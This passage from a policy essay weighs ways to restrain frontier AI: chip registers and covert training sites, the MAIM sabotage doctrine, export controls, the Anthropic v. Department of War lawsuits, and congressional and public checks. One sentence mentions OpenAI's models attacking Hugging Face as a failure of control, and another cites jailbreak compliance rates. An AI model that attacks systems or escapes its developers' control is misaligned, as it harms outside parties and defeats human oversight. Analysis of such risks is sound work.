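| 4×10^27 | 500,000 | 9×10^14 | 103 days |
| 4×10^27 | 10,000 | 9×10^14 | 14 years |

On the newer figures, inspectors would have more time to stop a hidden site from matching the leaders, because a site of the same size would now need 14 years instead of eight. But the new chips would finish the older 10^27 run in only three and a half years, so they make cheating easier if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability rather than at whatever level the leaders have reached. The hidden site would also pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in 31 hours. Inspectors could not hope to interrupt the run in that time, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on their finding the site.

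More efficient algorithms shorten the time further. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the hidden team could match today's largest run soonest by waiting about two and a half years and then training for one, a total of about 3.5 years instead of 14. If the halving took only four months, perhaps because AI was doing the research, the team would need about 2.1 years.

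Covert manufacture has a similar effect. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 of the largest chips, and each B200 contains two of them. If half the chips on a wafer work, 10,000 B200s require about 670 wafers, roughly 3% of a month's output at a factory that makes 20,000 wafers a month. A government could divert those wafers more easily than it could build a secret factory, although it would also need memory and equipment to assemble the finished product.

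| What happens at a hidden site that starts with 10,000 B200s | Time to match a run of 4×10^27 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 14 years |
| It gains 10,000 chips a year | 4.4 years |
| The computing power needed halves every eight months | 3.5 years |
| Both | 2.5 years |

These results assume that the team must choose its algorithms when training starts, and they leave out the resources needed for experiments, which would slow the project. The times are still short compared with how long countries took to establish and respond to breaches of earlier treaties. A chip count that gives 14 years' warning today may give much less by the time a treaty takes effect. The draft treaty therefore bans some research, which would slow the improvement in algorithms. Inspectors would find that ban far harder to verify than the limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better method with a whiteboard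 and a modest computer.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that verification will work. Training used to resemble one long, uniform calculation, but developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. Much of that work looks like ordinary use of a model. It also needs less communication between chips, so a cheat could spread it across several small sites. The tools that could distinguish this training from ordinary use need years of testing, and governments are not yet close to installing them.

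Inspections would also be politically difficult, because an American president and China's leaders would both have to let foreign inspectors near computers that serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies. An American administration that objects to a UN panel with no power to inspect seems unlikely to agree.

Leaving out difficult governments would not solve this. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, which criticises an earlier version of Amodei's ideas, argues that a closed group of states would lack verification and legitimacy, because a biological weapon or an out-of-control AI system would not stop at its borders. The objection applies to Amodei's second step if countries go no further. It is weaker against a pact that includes China, since most countries left outside have too few chips to train a leading model.

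Verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating, which is the best reply to the technical doubts. A government considering a secret project would have to evade every detection method at once. If four methods each had an independent 40% chance of exposing the site within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87%. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that is good at silencing its engineers is probably also good at hiding its power lines. Even so, leaders might not risk losing a treaty they valued.

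Weaker pacts also need less checking. The incident channel can work without inspectors, since each side benefits from a truthful warning about a model that has escaped. Checking an agreement to test models before release would require access to test results, but not to every chip in the country. Governments could check a cap on the size of new data centres mainly through satellite images and electricity records. They could try these weaker pacts while engineers developed the tools needed to check stronger ones, which is roughly what the employees' letter asked for.

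The longer governments wait, the harder chips will be to count, because chips will spread and algorithms will improve. Governments could start a register now without deciding whether they will ever want a halt. No government had announced a register by early December, and the United States and China were still treating each other's chip supplies mainly as something to compete over.

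## Can threats or the denial of chips restrain a rival state?

A government that cannot get a rival to sign a treaty can still try to slow it down by threatening to sabotage its AI projects or by cutting off its supply of chips. Both methods can work to some extent, but neither can replace a regulator, which wants companies to be careful. A rival state mainly wants not to fall behind, so it may attack a leading project even if that project is careful, and ignore a careless one that is losing.

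### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the best-known scheme of threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state which lost control of one could destroy the others along with itself. In either case, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. If every government expects such sabotage, none should bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

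The attacks would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by tampering with the data.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces attack data centres physically.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would normally start near the top of this list, which gives its rival a chance to back down before any physical attack. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such attacks as a last resort. They also want governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that one would kill fewer people.

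### When a threat deters

Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a cost greater than the gain. A state that might escape the cost will discount it, so the threat works only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival detects the project, and *q* is the chance that it then succeeds in sabotaging it. *G* is how much better off the state would be if it won the race than if it held back. *L* is how much worse off the state would be if sabotage stopped it than if it won, so *L* includes the lost benefits of winning as well as any other damage. The numbers below are invented.

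| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | *G* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor spying, hesitant rival | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Good spying, determined rival | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Good spying, determined rival, but sabotage only delays the project | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 2.2 | No |
| Good spying, determined rival, but holding back looks dangerous | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 14.4 | No |

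If the gain is 10 and the loss is 20, the chance of successful sabotage has to be more than one half. Chances of 0.6 and 0.5 multiply to only 0.3, which is too low.

David Abecassis thinks the real situation is closer to the row about delay. His essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives his own views, not those of the whole institute. He argues that developers who discover a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved copy, and that an attack on hardware would probably miss much of it. Even a guaranteed delay might not deter a government that expects to dominate the world in the end.

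Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the American research organisation RAND, made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They pointed out that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. In the formula, *L* is then barely larger than *G*. If *L* were 11 and *G* were 10, the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 91%. An attacker could raise *L* by threatening things outside the AI program, but that brings the two countries much closer to an ordinary war.

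The last row describes a state that would like to hold back but suspects its rival of racing in secret. That suspicion makes holding back look dangerous, so a threat that would otherwise have worked fails. A threat therefore needs to come with a promise that a state which stops will not be at its rival's mercy.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. They argue that the state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence, but of a more modest scheme than the original, one that would slow a race without necessarily preventing anyone from finishing it.

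### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence has three advantages that threats against AI projects lack.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes | Spies have to work out what a model inside a data centre can do |
| Red line | A nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else | Disputed, perhaps fully automated AI research |
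| Speed | Retaliation can wait, because missile submarines would survive a first strike | Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds |

The difference in speed is probably the most dangerous. A president with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, but one who fears a rival's superintelligence may believe that waiting means losing the ability to respond at all. Mazarr argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

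Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They say the nuclear parallel was mainly a teaching aid, and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

That comparison only partly supports them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows that a state can secretly damage a well-guarded project. But Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, and Iran went on enriching uranium. In June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites, after which international inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium. An attack can therefore leave the attacker knowing less about the project, which lowers *p* for the next attempt.

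Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The closer precedent is from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Unlike then, China can now hit American cities with nuclear weapons.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Mazarr does not find the threat believable. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is much easier to disrupt, because it depends on enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with lax security and on a fragile supply of chips.

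People who disagree about whether sabotage would work may be talking about different tasks. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take a war. Interrupting its most advanced training run might take one good team of hackers, but the company could repair the damage and start again. So the attacks a government would most readily carry out achieve the least. Abecassis reports that in role-playing exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both carried on more slowly. He had never seen sabotage stop AI development in these games, though he admits he had seen few of them.

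Better defences would make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence because it would slow both sides down, warns that AI projects may become highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. A government could then enforce its threat only with missiles. Barnett and Scher point out that governments could keep their projects visible and vulnerable in order to stabilise the arrangement. But if foreign saboteurs can get into a data centre, so can thieves, and Anthropic and others want much stronger protection for model weights.

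### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. He argues that such a project could improve itself quickly enough to leave every rival behind, and that its owners might easily lose control of it.

It is hard to tell from abroad when this line has been crossed. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, and Abecassis argues that no single step may look serious enough to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes poor visibility its main objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that fully automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice. They also argue that a red line need not be precise.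 The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

The power grid is a weak analogy because everyone would notice a national blackout. Uncertainty about the response can deter an attack, but uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed the line lets a cheating state carry on and can also lead a government to attack a project that never crossed it.

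Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that deterrence can lead to inspections. A state that fears sabotage may prefer to open its data centres and prove that it is doing nothing provocative. Abecassis calls this circular, since the threat needs a red line that the rival can monitor, which is possible only after the inspections that the threat is supposed to produce. Spying might be enough to get started, but he thinks it would be better to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can at least count chips. That would mean giving up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

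Mazarr fears that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories in near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would have this effect. The fear would probably exist anyway, but a public doctrine of attacking first would give frightened officials a ready-made plan for doing so.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also keep itself well informed, avoid falling far behind and make its society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single decisive moment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, another RAND proposal, also emphasise resilience and say they are not trying to limit the pace of AI. Such plans might prevent a war, but they put no check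 on either country's AI development. If Mazarr is wrong about how gradual the change will be, nothing in his plan would stop a reckless project.

### Recklessness or a rival's lead?

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt described MAIM as a way to keep a strategic lead, stop conflicts from escalating and hold back rivals and malicious actors. They did not list more careful AI development as an aim, although they hoped to prevent a loss of control. A red line at fully automated research would help both to restrain rivals and to prevent a loss of control, since that research could bring either dominance or disaster.

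In other cases, preventing a rival from gaining an advantage and preventing a loss of control would call for different actions. If an American project tested every model thoroughly and was about to gain a two-year lead, China would still have a strong reason to sabotage it. If a Chinese project was a year behind and skipped its safety tests, Washington might leave it alone until something went wrong, because the project threatened nobody's position. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face was a failure of control, but it gave the United States no new strategic advantage for a rival to fear.

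Sabotage could even make a project less safe. Someone who secretly corrupts a model's training data cannot be sure how the model will behave afterwards, and engineers rushing to recover lost months may skip tests. If MAIM works, it restrains states from racing for dominance, but it is a poor substitute for a regulator who cares about how a model is built.

### Denying chips through companies

Export controls are a gentler form of coercion, and unlike MAIM they are in daily use. Since October 2022 the US government has required licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It has no authority over the Chinese government, but it can regulate Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips. It also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. This gives it leverage over TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which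 could hardly operate without American equipment and customers.

In this way, a state can use its power over domestic firms, and over foreign firms that depend on it, to restrain another state, at least until that state finds a way around the limits.

Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but one legal way around this was to rent access to them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's old opinions on cloud computing put remote access outside export law. Those opinions also weakened the legal case for the June order against Anthropic.

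The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule controls the chips and does not treat renting as an export, so it does not directly contradict the earlier opinions.

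"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach this limit. The limit is strict, because at the speeds used earlier, that many chips would need over 400 years to match the largest training run of 2026. Linked data centres count as one, which should stop a customer from splitting a big run across small sites.

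Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and that countries that tolerate evasion face the threat of penalties such as import restrictions.

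The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A licence depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so the rule covers Chinese companies but not British ones, regardless of their safety practices.

### Both governments and the H200

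US decisions on the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, show how easily a government can put other aims ahead of safety. Trump agreed to allow sales to approved Chinese customers after a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia. The US began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve them faster.

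Kessler told Congress in July that China and Hong Kong had received only a "very small quantity" of chips (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. The November rule has since made large overseas sites harder to use.

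On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, and that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If a company could connect them efficiently, those H200s could match the largest training run of 2026 in a little over six months.

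China's government is holding back its own AI companies, which want more computing power, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. It is using its authority over firms much as Washington does, and for an equally strategic reason. The episode also shows that denial has limits as a bargaining tool, because a government that has come to expect bans may refuse the goods when a ban ends.

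### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Export controls have probably limited how much computing power Chinese companies have, but their effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the controls work, citing an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites executives at Chinese laboratories who name a shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these laboratories and has long campaigned for controls. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

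Even so, Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in South-East Asia on chips they could not legally import.

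A small gap could mean that the controls failed, or that they worked and companies found ways round them. Nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built with free access to chips. The November rule offers a partial test. If rented chips explain much of China's success and officials enforce the rule, the gap should widen over the next year or two. If it stays the same, Chinese engineers have probably found other ways to get computing power or learned to manage with less.

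### Does a lead buy time?

Anthropic argues more broadly that denial can make AI safer. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from smuggling chips, using them remotely and distilling American models. When the two countries are close, companies rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate them. A country two years ahead could spend some of that time on testing. Anthropic also expects China to listen more on safety if the United States is well ahead.

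It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful, so slowing them reduces the danger directly. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse more than loss of control, but they are a reason to think it matters who is ahead.

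The weak point in Anthropic's argument is that a lead makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. A country with a 12-month lead could easily absorb the 60-day waits that Amodei proposes. But the United States already had a lead in 2025, and its officials used the fear of China as a reason to regulate less. A government that values its lead for its own sake will not want to give up any of it. The argument would be much stronger if the law required companies to slow down once the lead reached a certain size.

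Denying a rival chips may also make the race harder to slow. A Chinese official who sees Washington cutting off chips has good reason to suspect that an American proposal for a joint slowdown is another way of holding China back. A two-year lead is also the kind of advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to prevent by sabotage. Their own strategy combines keeping chips from rivals with using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, so chip controls that succeed could provoke that sabotage.

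The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before 2022, and that Chinese factories still lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make enough fast memory. That is a good reply to the claim that export controls caused the whole effort. But Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, and the American ban, followed by Beijing's own restrictions, has left them few alternatives to buying from Chinese chipmakers.

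How much this matters depends on timing. If the most dangerous period comes before 2030, China probably cannot catch up in chipmaking soon enough, and the controls would have served their purpose. If it comes later, the controls may have helped create a separate chip industry that Washington cannot influence. That industry would also be harder to inspect, because inspectors could trace TSMC's chips fairly easily with Taiwan's help but would need Beijing's permission to count chips from a Chinese factory.

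### Who judges the accusation?

A state that threatens a rival or denies it chips decides for itself whether its accusation is true and what the punishment should be. It will often rely on secret intelligence, which can be badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. An AI program would be harder to assess than a chemical weapons plant, and the accuser would gain from slowing the program down even if the accusation were false.

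In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the chip controls. The United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to decide. Even if a WTO panel ruled against it, the United States could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington has blocked new appointments.

A state that has no court to appeal to can still retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new export rule of its own. The two governments settled the dispute by weighing how much damage each could do, without considering AI safety.

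Anthropic could negotiate an end to the June order, but China has no similar way to end the chip controls. The American government has never said what a Chinese laboratory would have to do to make its models safe enough for the controls to be lifted.

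## Can courts, legislatures and voters restrain their own government?

A government that no foreign court can bind can still lose a case in its own courts, a budget vote or an election. Whether these checks restrain a state AI program depends on how much judges, legislators and voters know about it, and on whether they will overrule officials who cite national security. The fullest recent test is a lawsuit that began when an AI company tried to limit how the US government could use its models.

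### Anthropic v. Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had never foreseen.

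On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

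Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted against it under two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under it.

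In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's announcement. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases of AI "during an active military conflict".

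Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as the 2010 law defines one. The department's justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. The department's lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military had it. Lin also noted that officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model while calling the company a threat.

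*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (*Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force and Lin had no power over it, so the announcement did not defy the ruling, though it looked as if it did.

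On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so even a well-meant restriction could count as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

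| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency relief | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused a contract term |

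The two courts interpreted the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years, and had even given it a contract, before the negotiations collapsed. That is a fair point, but Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for distrusting the company.

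Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider boycott remains unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic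 PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

### How far judges will go

A court can protect a company fairly quickly, but it can't settle the law as fast as AI develops. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final ruling took another five months, and in that time Anthropic announced Mythos and then released Fable 5. Appeals could take years.

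Deference to the military was probably a bigger obstacle than delay. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of that kind. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could shut out almost any AI company that argues with it.

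American judges do not always defer. In August a different panel of the same appeals court partly reversed a decision in the Pentagon's favour about DJI, a drone maker the department had listed as a Chinese military company, and sent the case back for further proceedings (Garcia, 2026). In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than eight weeks, and he gave the mills back. The justices had a stronger legal basis in that case because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided not to.

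Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have stopped the government from using AI for surveillance. Neither court had to decide whether such surveillance was lawful, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The case was about whether a company can refuse the government without facing ruin, a question that would not arise if the government owned the models.

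A lawsuit against a government AI project would need someone with the right to sue and a law that the project violates. A reckless training run injures nobody until something goes wrong, and no American statute forbids the government from conducting one. Judges could therefore do little about it unless legislators acted first.

### Money, hearings and statutes

The US Congress has more power over a government AI project than any court, because it can refuse to pay for one. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Newspapers had reported on the program, and both parties disliked it. But Congress allowed some of the tools to be kept for foreign intelligence, and journalists later found that parts of the work had moved to the National Security Agency.

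Congress also passes a defence bill every year, to which it can attach conditions that a president would find awkward to veto. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association reported the Senate panel's approval in its July issue (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to put robust limits in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

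Kelly's provision covers how the armed forces use AI. Congress could also restrict development, for example by banning federal spending on any training run above a certain size unless an independent inspector had approved it. This condition would bind a government laboratory more tightly than the September Accord binds companies, because officials who knowingly violate the spending terms of an appropriation commit a crime.

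Hearings and compulsory reports are useful only if officials answer properly. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees why he was excluding Anthropic and why no milder measure would suffice. His letters did not describe any milder measure the department had considered. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. From January, committees under the new Democratic majorities can demand documents and testimony, which may produce better answers.

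But Congress may not want restraint. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI advises Congress, and many legislators fear China as much as the president does. In the late 1950s several senators, including John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Eisenhower had secret evidence that they were probably wrong, and resisted some of the spending they wanted. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won. His officials soon found that the gap favoured the United States, but the build-up continued.

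### What voters want

American voters seem to want AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

A person gives up nothing by answering that way. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, a child's chatbot or human extinction, and may still oppose a slowdown that would let China take the lead. Voters also choose between candidates on many subjects at once. A politician can ignore a 64% majority if few people in it would change their vote over AI, and can do so more safely if the other party has no clear policy either.

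Most respondents were presumably thinking of companies' products. They might worry more about a secret government project, or they might trust it because it was meant to protect them. The missile gap suggests that voters who fear a rival can reward a politician for racing that rival.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

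The suit seeks more than any government did in 2026, since it targets development as well as release. It will probably struggle, because California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may feel that legislators should decide the future of an industry. If the case gets far enough, it could still force companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

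The plaintiffs could not bring the same suit against a federal AI laboratory. California's business laws do not govern the federal government, which people can sue only where Congress has allowed it. Moving AI development from companies to the government would therefore take away a legal option that citizens are now trying to use, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

### Staff who refuse or report

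An AI project needs skilled people, and they can refuse to work on it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the project went on without him. Refusals slow a government down only if many people refuse together, or if those who leave are very hard to replace.

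The 1,100 employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI were asking the government for help, and few were threatening to quit. But 38 AI workers have opposed the government in court, telling Judge Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage people who understand AI from debating its dangers.

Federal employees may also take secret information to an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from inside, or to the intelligence committees in Congress. If they give it to a newspaper instead, they risk prison. The official route depends on inspectors being hard for the president to remove, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

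### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

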